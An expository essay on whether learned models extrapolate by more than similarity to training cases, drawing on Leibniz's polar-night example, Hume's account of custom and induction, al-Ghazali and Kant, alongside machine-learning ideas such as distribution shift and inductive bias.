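# Whether learned models extrapolate by more than similarity to past cases

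## The question and the terms it uses

Machine learning is the practice of fitting a function to examples instead of writing it by hand. The result, a learned model, takes an input (a photograph, a sentence, the position of a ball) and returns a prediction. People then use the model on new inputs, some of them quite unlike any of the examples. This report asks whether the model's predictions on those inputs rest on anything more than similarity to past cases. Philosophers asked the same question about people and animals long before computers existed. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, used the word "custom" for the habit, formed by repetition, of expecting an event to be followed by what usually followed similar events. A generation earlier, the German philosopher G. W. Leibniz had described a case in which that habit goes wrong.

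Leibniz (2005), in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, pointed out that the Greeks, the Romans and all other nations had always found that day turned into night, and night into day, within twenty-four hours. (The year is that of Jonathan Bennett's modernised English version; Leibniz wrote the book, a commentary on John Locke, around 1704.) Anyone who took this pattern for a universal rule was mistaken, because observers in the far north had found the contrary. More observations in Athens would not have revealed the exception. In the original French, Leibniz names the place as Nova Zembla, the Arctic archipelago now called Novaya Zemlya, where the winter night lasts for weeks.

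An astronomer who had never left Athens could have calculated that the sun does not rise in midwinter in the far north. The height of the noon sun above the horizon, in degrees, is 90 minus the latitude plus the sun's declination. The declination is the latitude where the sun is overhead on that date, and it is negative in the northern winter, falling to about −23.4. At 76° north, roughly where the Dutch navigator Willem Barents and his crew spent the winter of 1596–97, the noon height is negative whenever the declination is below −14, so the sun does not rise from early November to early February. The example of the astronomer comes from *Monadology*, a short treatise of 1714, in which Leibniz wrote that most of us expect daylight tomorrow only because it has always come so far, and that only the astronomer expects it on rational grounds. In three-fourths of our actions, he wrote, "we are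 nothing but empirics", meaning people like the physicians of his day who had practice and no theory.

The astronomer's formula has an exception too. On 24 January 1597, members of Barents's crew reported seeing the sun above the horizon about two weeks before its calculated return, when the formula put it some five degrees too low. Their shipmates suspected a mistake in the calendar. In *Astronomical Observations During Willem Barents's Third Voyage to the North (1596–97)*, van der Werf (1998) found that the dates in the expedition's diary were correct to within three days and that the sighting fits many, though not all, of the features of a known Arctic mirage. In *Gerrit de Veer's true and perfect description of the Novaya Zemlya effect*, van der Werf, Können and colleagues (2003) traced the paths of light rays through the air and showed that one common type of temperature inversion (warm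 air lying over cold, which bends light around the curve of the earth) accounts for all the details in the report. The formula extrapolated much further than habit did, but it failed here because it did not account for the air. Leibniz had advised people to look for the reason behind a regularity so that they would know when to allow for exceptions.

### Three questions about one prediction

The example holds three separate questions, which are easy to run together.

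- Computation: from what does the system produce its prediction? The ordinary Athenian relies on similarity-based expectation, which means predicting for a new case what held in the past cases closest to it, under a measure of closeness that one fixes before making the prediction. The astronomer relies on rule-based generalisation, which means computing the answer by an operation that applies equally to near and distant cases, whatever stored cases lie nearby.
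- Justification: what would entitle anyone to rely on the prediction? Learning from experience seems to need the uniformity principle, the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and Hume argued that nobody can support it without going in a circle.
- Necessity: does the prediction involve a necessary connection, that is, a tie between events or properties by which one must follow the other, as opposed to merely always following it?

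Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose a program prints one sunrise and one sunset per day for any place on earth. It follows a rule, which it applies to Athens and Nova Zembla in exactly the same way, but no one would be justified in relying on it in the Arctic. Now suppose a baker in Athens opens his shutters by last year's sunrise times for the same date. He will be right to within a minute or two all year, and arguably has some justification for relying on those times, even though nothing in his table represents the tilt of the earth or any other law.

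A prediction can also be well justified without being necessarily true. Leibniz denied that the alternation of day and night is a necessary truth, even in Greece, because neither the earth nor the sun exists necessarily and the sun may one day be gone. The astronomer still has far better grounds than the baker for expecting daylight tomorrow. Philosophers disagree about whether good grounds must involve some weaker kind of necessity, such as a law of nature.

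The baker and the astronomer also make the same predictions for every ordinary morning in Athens. Their predictions differ only in unusual places, so even a long record of success on usual cases cannot show which method produced it. It is hard to find out how a learned model arrives at its answers for the same reason.

### Training, testing and the distribution behind them

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. A developer might give a neural network (a model built from many layers of simple arithmetic units) ten thousand photographs labelled "cat" or "dog" and change its numbers a little after each batch so that it mislabels fewer photographs. Test data are examples that the developer keeps out of training, such as another thousand labelled photographs, and uses afterwards to count the model's errors.

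The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples come. For the pet photographs it might be whatever mixture of indoor shots, garden shots and blurred close-ups people upload to one website. Write $D$ for this distribution, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $h$ for the model. The model's error is then the probability of a wrong label on a random example:

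$$\mathrm{err}_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x) \neq y]$$

The subscript matters because a low error under $D$ does not, by itself, imply anything about the error under some other distribution $D'$. Most classical guarantees about learning assume that test cases come from the same $D$ as the training cases, and the developer can make that true by shuffling all eleven thousand photographs and picking the test set at random. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) compare this assumption to an exam that contains only the types of problem the class has covered.

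An input is out of distribution (OOD) if it comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) gives a clear example, in which a model trained to add numbers with up to 16 digits is asked to add numbers with 100. Aaronson and colleagues give an example that seems far more trivial. If the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph of a cat or a dog, then a new photograph in which that pixel is yellow is also, strictly speaking, out of distribution.

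The label "OOD" is therefore nearly useless until someone states how far the two distributions differ. One available measure is the weight ratio, which Aaronson and colleagues take over from earlier work. Consider every event $E$ whose probability in the test distribution is at least some threshold $\epsilon$, divide its probability in training by its probability in testing, and keep the lowest value:

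$$\rho_{D,D'}(\epsilon) = \inf_{E:\,\Pr_{D'}[E]\ge\epsilon} \frac{\Pr_{D}[E]}{\Pr_{D'}[E]}$$

If night-time shots make up one in a thousand training photographs and half of the photographs that users later submit, the ratio at $\epsilon = 0.5$ is at most 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002. The ratio is zero for the 100-digit sums, because training contained none, but it is also zero for a batch of photographs with a yellow pixel in the corner. This makes the sums and the photographs equally far from training, which can't be what anybody means by "far", so deciding which cases are similar takes more than comparing raw probabilities.

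Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one function to another when both fit the training data equally well. In the pixel example, two functions fit the training photographs perfectly. One always reports the animal, and the other reports the animal when the corner pixel is red and the opposite animal when it is not. They disagree on every photograph with a yellow corner, and the training data give no basis for choosing between them. The inductive bias here is whatever makes the network ignore the pixel. Aaronson and colleagues remark that no one seriously expects a practical system to fail this test, so such a bias must exist, and the assumption that the training and test distributions match does not explain it.

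Whether the first function is simpler than the pixel-dependent one depends on the representation, the features or coordinates in which a model describes its inputs. The designer may choose the representation, or the model may learn it. One model might describe a photograph as a grid of colours, another as a few numbers for ear shape and snout length. Aaronson and colleagues point out that one could set up the available functions so that the pixel-dependent one is natural to express and the first is complicated, and that a learner that favours simple functions would then pick the wrong one.

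What counts as extrapolation also depends on how the inputs are represented. Interpolation is prediction inside the region that the training inputs cover, and extrapolation is prediction outside it. If sums are described by their length, going from 16 digits to 100 is extrapolation by a wide margin. But sums can also be described column by column. Each column holds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. A modest training set covers all of them, so the only new thing about the 100-digit sum is that it has more columns.

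### How the test cases can differ

The probability of an input together with its label, $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, is the product of two factors, either of which can change. $P(x)$ is how often each input occurs, and $P(y \mid x)$ is how likely each label is for a given input.

Researchers usually call it covariate shift when only the inputs change and the relation between input and output stays the same. The long sums are an example, since addition is the same function at every length. Nova Zembla is another, provided that the inputs include both latitude and date, because the same formula gives an ordinary winter day in Athens and a polar night at 76° north.

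In other cases the relation between input and output changes, so the same input goes with a different output (usually called concept shift). If the sun went out, as Leibniz imagined, the same latitude and date would bring darkness instead of day. No method that uses only latitude and date could predict this change, whether it works by rule or by similarity. The mirage of 1597 is another example, because an unusual layering of the air changed what an observer at that latitude saw on that date.

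Whether a shift counts as a change of inputs or a change of relation depends on which variables the model receives. If latitude is left out and the date is the only input, the voyage from Athens to Nova Zembla becomes a change of relation, because the same January day that has a sunrise in Athens has none in Nova Zembla. If air temperature is added to the original inputs, the mirage becomes only a change of inputs. A claim that "the relation stayed the same" therefore means little unless the reader knows which variables the model received.

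New combinations of familiar parts are formally a change of inputs, but they deserve separate treatment because every part has occurred in training and only the pairing is new. Knowing the parts helps only if one also knows the right way to combine them. Suppose a traveller has spent January and June in Amsterdam, where daylight lasts about 8 hours and 17 hours respectively, and June in Nova Zembla, where it lasts 24. The traveller knows both the month and the place, but has never seen Nova Zembla in January, when it has no daylight. The obvious way to combine the parts is to add the 7 extra hours that Nova Zembla had in June to Amsterdam's 8 hours in January, which wrongly predicts 15 hours.

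Wei builds a definition on the case in which the relation stays fixed. Let $E$ stand for whatever varies between settings, such as the length of a sum, and let $f^*$ be the true function and $\hat f$ the model. The model achieves what Wei calls causal generalisation if $\hat f(x,E) = f^*(x)$ for every input and every setting. This describes the target well, but it concerns only whether the answers are right. A huge table of all sums up to 100 digits would meet the definition for those lengths without doing any addition. "Causal" is also an odd word for arithmetic, where no event causes another. Being correct in every setting, computing by rule and knowing causes are different achievements, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others.

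### The thesis and what would count against it

This report tests the thesis that, on inputs outside its training distribution, a learned model computes its answers only by similarity-based expectation. Because the thesis is about computation, refuting it would leave open the questions of justification and necessity, as the example of the program that predicts a daily Arctic sunrise shows.

Three kinds of evidence would count against the thesis. A model might answer correctly, more often than luck would explain, when its nearest training cases point to a wrong answer. Its accuracy might hold steady as test cases move farther from the training data. Or a researcher might find a component inside the model that performs the same operation on near and distant inputs, alter it, and see the answers change at every distance. A high score on test data from the training distribution does not count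 against the thesis, and neither does a correct answer on an OOD input when the nearest training cases have that same answer.

Wei sets a harsher standard for exact tasks like addition, on which any accuracy below 100% proves that the model has learned a statistical pattern rather than the rule. This seems too strict, because a person who knows how to carry still sometimes forgets to, especially in long sums. The pattern of the errors is better evidence than their number. Errors that become more common as the number of steps grows suggest that the model is applying a rule unreliably, while wrong answers that match the answers to similar sums in the training data suggest that it is relying on similarity to past cases.

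These tests work only if the measure of closeness is fixed beforehand. Otherwise a defender of the thesis can answer any success by redescribing the inputs so that the test case counts as close to the training data. If a model adds two 100-digit numbers correctly, for instance, the defender could compare columns instead of lengths and say that the model only matched each column to one of 200 familiar combinations of two digits and a carry. That may be true, but the model also had to pass the carry from each column to the next, and a procedure that does this at any length is already an operation of the kind the thesis rules out.

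## Hume on custom: expecting like effects from like causes

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, Hume summed up all that people conclude from experience in one sentence: "From causes, which appear similar, we expect similar effects." This comes close to the thesis about learned models, but it is about people. *Sceptical Doubts* is the fourth section of the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), where Hume shortened and reworked an argument from his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). In both books he argues first that no reasoning leads from past cases to new ones, and then that habit leads us from one to the other.

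### The argument against any proof of uniformity

Hume divides what people can know into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Pythagoras's theorem is a relation of ideas, because thought alone can establish it and denying it leads to a contradiction. "The sun will rise tomorrow" is a matter of fact. The claim that it won't may be false, but it makes sense and involves no contradiction.

1. To get beyond what we now perceive or remember, we rely on cause and effect. A man believes that his friend is in France because he has had a letter from him.
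2. We learn causes and effects only from experience. Adam, even with perfect powers of reason, could not have told from the look of water that it would drown him.
3. Experience covers only the objects and times that we have observed. "The bread I ate nourished me" and "other bread that looks like it will nourish me" are different propositions, and something has to connect them.
4. The connecting link would have to be the uniformity principle. In *Of the Inference from the Impression to the Idea*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume says that reason would have to rely on it to lead us from one proposition to the other.
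5. No demonstration proves the principle, because we can conceive of a change in the course of nature without contradiction. Hume imagines something that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in every other way, but tastes of salt or burns like fire.
6. No argument from experience proves it either, because every argument from experience already assumes it.

If the only kinds of argument are demonstrations and arguments from experience, then no argument supports the uniformity principle, and no chain of reasoning leads from the loaves we have already eaten to what we expect of the next one.

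Hume claims that we learn causes only from experience, which people tend to resist when the example is familiar. When one billiard ball rolls toward another, it seems obvious that the second will move when hit. Hume argues that someone new to the world could just as easily imagine both balls stopping dead, or the first rolling straight back, and would have no ground for preferring any of these outcomes. We think we could have predicted the result without experience only because our habit of expecting it is so strong that we no longer notice it.

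Hume also considers the objection that bread must have some power to nourish, since it has nourished people, and that the next loaf must nourish too if it has the same power. In the *Treatise* he grants, for the sake of argument, that such powers exist and that their effects follow from them. But nobody perceives the power. We perceive colour and texture, and experience shows at most that the loaves we ate had the power when we ate them. Concluding that the next loaf has it because it looks the same repeats the original inference. In the *Enquiry* he adds that the hidden nature of things might change while their appearance stays the same. This would be a case of concept shift, and we couldn't detect it by looking at the bread.

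Hume shows that nobody can demonstrate that the next loaf will nourish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* points out that someone might still demonstrate that it is *likely* to, and the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory bear on whether this is possible. The uniformity principle is also vague. If it means that nature is uniform in every respect, the winter night on Nova Zembla refutes it, and if it means only some respects, someone has to specify them, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman later showed to be much harder than it looks. But one can state the argument without the principle. I can suppose without contradiction that the next loaf will poison me, and my only evidence that it won't comes from other loaves.

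### Custom as the source of expectation

Everybody expects the next loaf to nourish them, so if argument does not lead them to expect it, something else must. In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, the next section of the *Enquiry*, Hume says that it is custom. His main evidence is the effect of repetition. Nobody who had seen just one body move after a blow could infer that every other body will do the same, but after a thousand such cases people infer it without hesitation. Hume assumes that reasoning could not give different results from one case and from a thousand identical ones. Someone who reasons about one circle, for example, reaches the same conclusions as someone who has surveyed every circle in the universe. He concludes that the difference must lie in a habit that the repetition has formed.

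This seems too quick. A formula that Pierre-Simon Laplace published in the 1770s gives the probability that the next trial will succeed, after $n$ successes in $n$ trials, as

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Laplace's formula puts the probability that the next trial succeeds at 2/3 after one success and about 0.999 after a thousand in a row, so Hume was wrong that reasoning cannot respond to repetition. But Laplace had to assume that the chance of success is the same on every trial, past and future, and that before the first trial every value of that chance was equally likely. The first assumption is a version of the uniformity principle, which Hume said nobody could prove.

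Custom also works without any conscious reference to the past. In *Of the causes of belief*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume describes a traveller who stops at a river. The traveller knows from experience what would happen if he walked on, but he doesn't recall any drownings he has seen or heard of. The idea of water brings to mind the idea of sinking, which brings to mind the idea of suffocation. So the claim that people rely on custom does not imply that they look up stored cases and compare them, and finding no such lookup inside a learned model would not refute Hume.

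The strength of the expectation depends on two things. One is the number of past cases: Hume, in *Of the probability of causes*, says that the habit gains new force from each instance. The other is how close they are. Hume, in *Of the Reason of Animals*, says that an inference from a less than perfect likeness still has some force, "in proportion to the degree of similarity and resemblance". He gives the example of anatomists who have shown that blood circulates in a frog or a fish and who therefore presume that it circulates in all animals. Hume wrote no formulas, but a modern reader could combine the two remarks in one. Let $x$ be the new case, let $x_i$ be the past cases with outcomes $y_i$, and let $s$ measure similarity. The force with which someone expects the outcome $y$ is then

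$$F(y) = \sum_{i\,:\,y_i = y} s(x, x_i)$$

The formula counts each past case in favour of its own outcome, and gives it more weight the more it resembles the new case. This is a graded form of similarity-based expectation. The result depends on $s$, which the formula does not specify.

Hume thought that animals infer in the same way. A horse learns what height it can jump, and an old greyhound leaves the tiring part of the chase to younger dogs and waits where the hare will double back. A dog learns to answer to its name, which is an arbitrary sound. These animals surely have no proof that nature is uniform, since even philosophers can't find one. Small children have no proof either, yet they learn to avoid candles after one burn. Hume extends the conclusion to most adults, and to philosophers in daily life. He acknowledges that this is an argument from analogy. It shows that learning from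 experience doesn't require an argument for uniformity. It leaves open whether people sometimes do more than animals do, and Hume lists several ways in which people surpass them, such as following longer chains of consequences and separating the circumstance that matters from those that merely accompany it.

Hume describes the match between habit and the world as "a kind of pre-established harmony" between the course of nature and the course of our ideas, borrowing Leibniz's phrase for the agreement of mind and body. He says that our species could not survive without this correspondence, and that instinct secures it better than reasoning, which is slow, absent in infants and prone to error. At most, this explains why our habits suit the conditions people have usually lived in. It gives no reason to expect them to work in other conditions, which was Leibniz's complaint.

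### The idea of necessity

People say that the second billiard ball *had to* move, not just that it did. Hume needs to explain where they got this idea, because he holds that every simple idea first comes from a corresponding impression, something sensed or felt. He looks for this impression in the seventh section of the *Enquiry*. In a single collision we see one motion and then another, but no tie between them. After many collisions we still see nothing new in the balls, but we now feel our mind pass from the sight of the first ball to the expectation that the second will move. Hume concludes that this feeling is the impression from which we form the idea of necessary connection. He had suggested in the *Treatise* that "the necessary connection depends on the inference", the reverse of what one would expect.

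He then defines "cause" twice, first by what happens in the world and then by what happens in the observer. In the first definition, a cause is an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. In the second, it is an object followed by another, whose appearance always leads the mind to think of that other. He adds to the first definition, as if restating it, that the second object would never have existed without the first, but this is a different claim. In a village where a cock has crowed before every sunrise, crowing is always followed by sunrise, but the sun would have risen without the cock. A creature that has learned only which events follow which cannot know this unless it has also seen a morning when the cock was silent.

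Al-Ghazali, a Persian theologian, had separated habit from necessity some 650 years earlier. In *The Incoherence of the Philosophers*, finished around 1095, he considers a piece of cotton that burns when it touches fire. He argues that we observe only that the cotton burns *when* it touches the fire, not that it burns *because of* the fire. In his view, God causes the burning and could bring about the contact without it. His opponents object that a man could then not be sure that the book he left at home had not turned into a boy. Al-Ghazali replies that God has followed a regular habit, and that its repetition fixes in our minds the belief that things will go on in the same way. Like Hume, he explains our confidence by repetition, but he attributes the repetition to God's habit. In the same discussion he offers a second account, in which fire does have a nature that makes it burn things,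 and scholars disagree about which he preferred. Hume knew a European version of the theory that God causes such effects from Nicolas Malebranche. He rejected it, arguing that we understand how a mind could move a body no better than how one body could move another.

### Whether custom goes beyond matching appearances

Several of Hume's own examples don't fit the simple account of custom given so far, in which we see a familiar sort of thing and expect what has usually followed it.

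Hume says that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet no one expects them all to taste the same because they look the same. He uses eggs to show that we don't reason from likeness alone, since we come to rely on a likeness only after a long run of uniform results. The example also rules out the crudest version of similarity-based expectation, in which appearance alone determines what to expect. But a more careful version can account for it. By the formula above, someone who has eaten many eggs that looked the same and found that their taste varied will expect each taste only weakly. If another feature, such as the egg's age, turns out to go with the taste, that person can give it more weight from then on. The measure of similarity then comes from experience, but as long as it is fixed before the next egg, the expectation is still based on similarity.

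Inference from a single experiment is harder to explain by custom, because no one can form a habit from one instance. Yet Hume admits that we may discover a cause "merely by one experiment", if we make it with judgement and remove all irrelevant circumstances. He answers that although we have had only one experiment of this kind, we have had many millions that support the principle that like objects in like circumstances produce like effects. This principle has become habitual, and we apply it to the new case. Hume concludes that the inference still rests on custom, though indirectly.

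Custom does account for where the principle came from, but applying the principle looks like rule-based generalisation. Suppose a chemist makes a new compound, purifies it, and finds that it melts at 137.4 °C. She expects the next pure sample to melt at the same temperature, even if no substance she has handled before did. Her earlier cases supply only the relation "same again", which she applies to whatever value the one experiment gave. A defender of similarity could reply that this experiment resembles earlier careful experiments, which also gave the same result when repeated. It does, but she takes from those experiments a way of using a result, not the result itself, and it works equally well for a compound unlike any other. Repetition can apparently teach someone a rule, so a model that learned everything from examples might have learned rules too.

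Hume discusses a similar difference in a long note on reason and experience. The reigns of Nero and Tiberius make us fear that our own kings would become tyrants if freed from the control of laws and senates. A person who had seen fraud and cruelty only in private life could, "with the aid of a little thought", reach the same fear by treating them as instances of a general corruption of human nature. Hume insists that both inferences ultimately rest on experience. But only the first relies on past cases that directly resemble the one we fear.

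Hume's *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects* lists eight rules. Some restate his account of causation (a cause comes before its effect, is next to it, and is constantly joined with it). The fourth is that the same cause always produces the same effect, and the same effect always has the same cause. He says we derive this rule from experience, and that it lets us extend the result of one clear experiment to every case of the same kind without waiting for repetition. The fifth and sixth are for identifying which features matter. If different objects have the same effect, the cause is something they share, and if two similar objects have different effects, the cause is something in which they differ.

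Hume's sixth rule implies that in the photographs where the corner pixel is always red, the pixel cannot be what distinguishes the cats from the dogs, because both have it. But the rule does not exclude a function that would reverse the labels if the pixel were yellow. Ruling out that function would require a photograph with a yellow pixel, and Hume does recommend new experiments to find out whether each circumstance of the first one was essential. His rules are a method for improving the measure of closeness, and they require varied cases.

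The seventh rule is about quantities that rise and fall together, but Hume warns that the pattern may not continue. A certain degree of heat gives pleasure, and less heat gives less pleasure, but beyond some point more heat becomes painful. Suppose that baths at 30, 34 and 38 °C have each been nicer than the last. Anyone who extends the trend will expect a bath at 60 °C to be wonderful, and anyone who goes by the nearest past case will expect it to be about as nice as the one at 38 °C. Both will be wrong, because water at 60 °C scalds, so using a rule to predict new cases doesn't prevent mistakes if the rule is wrong.

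Rules and habits can also disagree within one person. In an earlier section of the *Treatise*, Hume describes a man who hangs from a high tower in an iron cage and trembles, although he knows he can't fall. His habit responds to the drop's similarity to other drops, while his judgement takes account of the iron. Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, thinks the eight rules are the reflective rules that Hume there attributes to wise people, in contrast to the hasty generalisations of the vulgar. If so, Hume recognised two ways of extending experience that can give opposite answers for the same case.

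The last example concerns imagination, not expectation. Early in the *Treatise*, Hume supposes that a man has seen every shade of blue except one. When the man sees the others arranged from deepest to lightest, he notices a gap. Hume believes that he could form the idea of the missing shade for himself. This contradicts the principle that every simple idea comes from a corresponding impression, but Hume calls the case too singular to be worth changing the principle for. *All the Logic I think Proper to Employ* (2025), a Cambridge University Press chapter listed under Elizabeth Radcliffe's name, calls the missing shade "a gross violation" of Hume's own eight rules. If the same effect always has the same cause, and all other simple ideas come from impressions, this one should too.

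The man needs little besides similarity to supply a shade missing from the middle of the row. If the shades are numbered 1 to 10 and number 6 is missing, copying the nearest shade he has seen gives him 5 or 7, which are already in the row. Averaging the two neighbours gives him 6. No past case contained that shade, so averaging goes a little beyond similarity-based expectation as defined, but only by blending the closest cases. If number 10 is missing instead, the two nearest shades are 8 and 9, whose average is 8.5. To reach 10, he would have to grasp the step from each shade to the next and take it once more. A gap at the end of the row would therefore have been a better test than Hume's gap in the middle, which calls only for interpolation.

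### Whether Hume denied that induction is justified

Most readers through history have taken Hume to be a sceptic who denied that past experience justifies any belief about the future. Hume argues that no chain of reasoning leads from past cases to the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the sceptical conclusion follows only with an extra premise, that every justified inference needs such a chain. Don Garrett and David Owen, two Hume scholars, deny that he relied on this premise. On their reading, he was doing cognitive psychology and concluded only that the faculty of reason does not produce these inferences. Others, among them Tom Beauchamp, Alexander Rosenberg and Annette Baier, think he was attacking only the kind of justification his rationalist contemporaries demanded. The difficulty for this second reading is that he argues against probable arguments as well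 as demonstrative ones.

Hume's wording supports Garrett and Owen's psychological reading in several places. In the *Treatise* he asks whether experience produces the new idea through the understanding or the imagination, which is a question about causes. He also describes the circularity in causal terms, saying that the presumption that nature is uniform cannot *arise* from probable reasoning because nothing can be both the cause and the effect of another thing. In the *Enquiry* he allows that the conclusion about new cases "may justly be inferred" from past ones, and he calls custom a principle "of equal weight and authority" with argument. But he also asks there what logic "secures you against" the possibility that nature will change, and someone interested only in psychology would not need to ask that. On balance the psychological reading fits the *Treatise* well and the *Enquiry* less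 well.

The sceptical problem remains whichever reading is right, because anyone who wants to justify a prediction must still say what supports it. Custom's past success cannot be the whole justification, because that success is itself a past regularity.

### Whether Hume believed in hidden powers

Hume often writes as if objects had real powers that we can't perceive. He says, for example, that nature conceals from us the powers on which the influence of objects entirely depends. Galen Strawson, in *The Secret Connexion* (1989), took such remarks literally and argued that Hume believed in real necessity in nature and denied only that we can know or properly conceive of it. Kenneth Winkler, in *The New Hume* (1991), defended the older view that Hume did not believe in such necessity.

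There is evidence for both readings, and the texts probably don't settle the matter. In a footnote to the passage about concealed powers, Hume warns that he is using "power" in "a loose and popular sense" and refers the reader to section seven for a more accurate account. There he says that when we call two objects connected, we mean only that they have become connected in our thought, which favours Winkler. But in a note to section seven, Hume says that by an object's power we mean the unknown circumstance that determines how great its effect will be, and it is hard to call a circumstance unknown without supposing that it exists.

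The dispute does not affect Hume's account of how we form expectations. In the *Treatise*, he allows that objects may influence one another by their particular powers, but he excludes those powers from the causes of belief because something entirely unknown "can have no hand in producing" a belief. Philosophers who appeal to laws of nature, or to Immanuel Kant's claim that the mind supplies the concept of cause, have to explain how a necessity that nobody perceives could give anyone a better reason to expect the next case to resemble the last.

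## Necessity as a further ground for inference

Some philosophers have answered that people can use a necessity without perceiving it. Leibniz thought that reason can prove necessary truths and apply them to cases nobody has met. Kant thought that we could not experience events unless we already treated them as governed by rules. In the twentieth century, David Armstrong, Fred Dretske and Michael Tooley argued that laws of nature are necessary relations between properties, and Armstrong held that we may infer these laws because they explain what we observe.

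### Leibniz on knowing why a regularity holds

In *The Monadology*, Leibniz described animals as guided by custom. A dog howls and runs away when it sees a stick because it remembers the pain a stick once caused. He added that one violent impression can have the same effect as a long habit.

In the *New Essays*, Leibniz argued that animals expect things that look alike to behave alike, without knowing whether the same reason is at work. He thought this was why people trap animals so easily. If a bird has fed safely from a heap of grain every morning for a week, all its experience suggests that the heap will be safe on the eighth morning too. Someone who knows that a hunter put the grain there to attract birds will expect a net eventually, because the hunter's plan explains both the safe mornings and why they will end.

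For Leibniz, a necessary truth is one whose opposite is impossible, and his main examples come from mathematics. No number of instances could prove such a truth, which is why Euclid proved even things that anyone can see from a drawing. But "there will be daylight tomorrow" is not a necessary truth, as Leibniz insisted, so it isn't obvious what role necessity plays in the astronomer's prediction.

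The necessity lies in the step from the premises to the conclusion. If the earth is a tilted sphere and the sun is very far away, the astronomer's formula for the height of the noon sun follows by geometry, and nobody can accept the premises and deny the formula without contradiction. But geometry does not guarantee that the earth is tilted or that it will still be turning tomorrow. Hume likewise said that geometry helps us apply a law of motion but that we owe the discovery of the law to experience. The astronomer therefore needs the uniformity principle just as much as the baker with his table of sunrise times does.

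The baker has to assume that a whole pattern of sunrises will repeat, while the astronomer assumes only that a few quantities will stay as they are. She can also work out what would happen if those quantities changed, which she could not do from the baker's table. If the Earth's tilt were 30 degrees, for instance, the edge of the polar night would move from latitude 66.6 to latitude 60.

This part of Leibniz's argument survives Hume's criticism, and it doesn't depend on his belief that the sources of necessary truths are innate. He compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins already outline the figure of Hercules, so that the block is more inclined to take that shape than any other. This part of the argument leaves open why anyone should expect the tilt to stay the same.

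### Kant on the order of events

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Causality* (2008), Kant agreed with Hume that the concept of a cause does not contain the concept of its effect, and that induction yields only what Kant called comparative universality, meaning that we have found no exception so far. But Kant thought that the concept of a cause implies strict universality, which allows no exceptions, and that we could not have acquired such a concept from habit.

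Kant's example in the *Prolegomena* (1783) is a stone in the sun. Someone who says "If the sun shines on a body for long enough, the body becomes warm" is only reporting which perceptions have followed which. To add that "The sun, through its light, is the cause of heat" is to claim that the warmth must follow. He admitted in a footnote that he did not learn this "must" from experience. Observation shows that the heat has always followed, and the understanding adds the concept of cause.

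Hume could reply that the added necessity is just a grander name for habit. Kant's answer, in the Second Analogy of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised in 1787), is roughly as follows.

1. Our perceptions always come one after another, whether or not anything outside us is changing. Someone who looks over a house may see the roof and then the door, but the roof did not exist before the door.
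2. Someone who watches a ship drift downstream also has one perception after another, but in this case the order belongs to the ship's positions as well.
3. We can't tell the two cases apart by comparing our perceptions with time itself, because nobody perceives time itself.
4. We can tell them apart only by treating the order of the ship's positions as fixed by a rule, under which the later state had to follow from something in the earlier one.
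5. So anyone who experiences an event as an event already treats it as following from something earlier by a rule.

Hume derived the idea of cause from our experience of one event following another. Kant claims that we could not have had that experience without the idea, so if his argument works, Hume put the two in the wrong order.

The fourth step is the doubtful one. In *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), P. F. Strawson objected that it shifts from a claim about how we perceive an event to a claim about the event itself. If the ship did move downstream, then anyone watching it in the normal way had to *see* its positions in that order, but it does not follow that the ship had to *move* that way. Lambeth, in *An Objection to Kant’s Second Analogy*, argues that we could use the concept of a logical condition to put our perceptions in an objective order, without needing the concept of a cause.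 Both objections count against the claim that every event has something that necessitates it. They do less damage to the weaker claim that noticing events at all requires some way of separating changes in the world from changes in one's own view of it.

### From "some cause" to a particular law

If Kant did prove that every event has a cause, then something made the stone warm. But his principle doesn't determine whether that was sunlight, hot ground or a nearby fire. It also doesn't imply that the same cause always has the same effect, so it doesn't guarantee that sunlight will warm the next stone. The Kant scholar Lewis White Beck called the first principle "every-event-some-cause" and the second "same-cause-same-effect", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Kant and Hume on Causality* repeats his names. Nunez, in *No inference necessary*, distinguishes both principles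 from knowledge of a single connection, such as the sun's warming of this stone.

Predicting the next case requires the principle "same cause, same effect", and scholars disagree about whether Kant meant to prove it. In Beck's view, Kant did not, and he agreed with Hume about particular laws. Vatansever (2018) describes a similar "modest reading" by Gerd Buchdahl, in which the Second Analogy answers only Hume's doubts about causation. Michael Friedman, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on Kant and Hume with Graciela De Pierris, thinks it also answers Hume's doubts about induction. Kant's wording favours Friedman's reading, since Kant repeatedly says that an event follows "always and necessarily" on something in the state before it, which sounds like a law and not just a single cause.

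But even if particular laws must exist, we still have to find out which ones they are, and Kant himself said that this requires experience.

Kant's favourite example was gravitation. Leibniz and the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens accepted Newton's proof that Jupiter's moons accelerate towards Jupiter by an amount that falls with the square of the distance, but they did not accept that Saturn and the sun also accelerate towards Jupiter in this way. They thought that a whirlpool of invisible matter surrounded each planet, and that the inverse-square law might hold only inside the whirlpool. Newton extended the law to all bodies by adopting an explicit rule of method, which was to treat certain qualities of all the bodies we can experiment on as qualities of all bodies. This is a version of the uniformity principle, and Kant wanted something firmer. He tried to prove, without relying on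 observation, that the basic laws of motion hold and that attraction acts between all parts of matter at any distance. These principles, combined with the observed orbits, were supposed to yield an inverse-square law that was necessary and strictly universal, even though people had needed observation to discover it.

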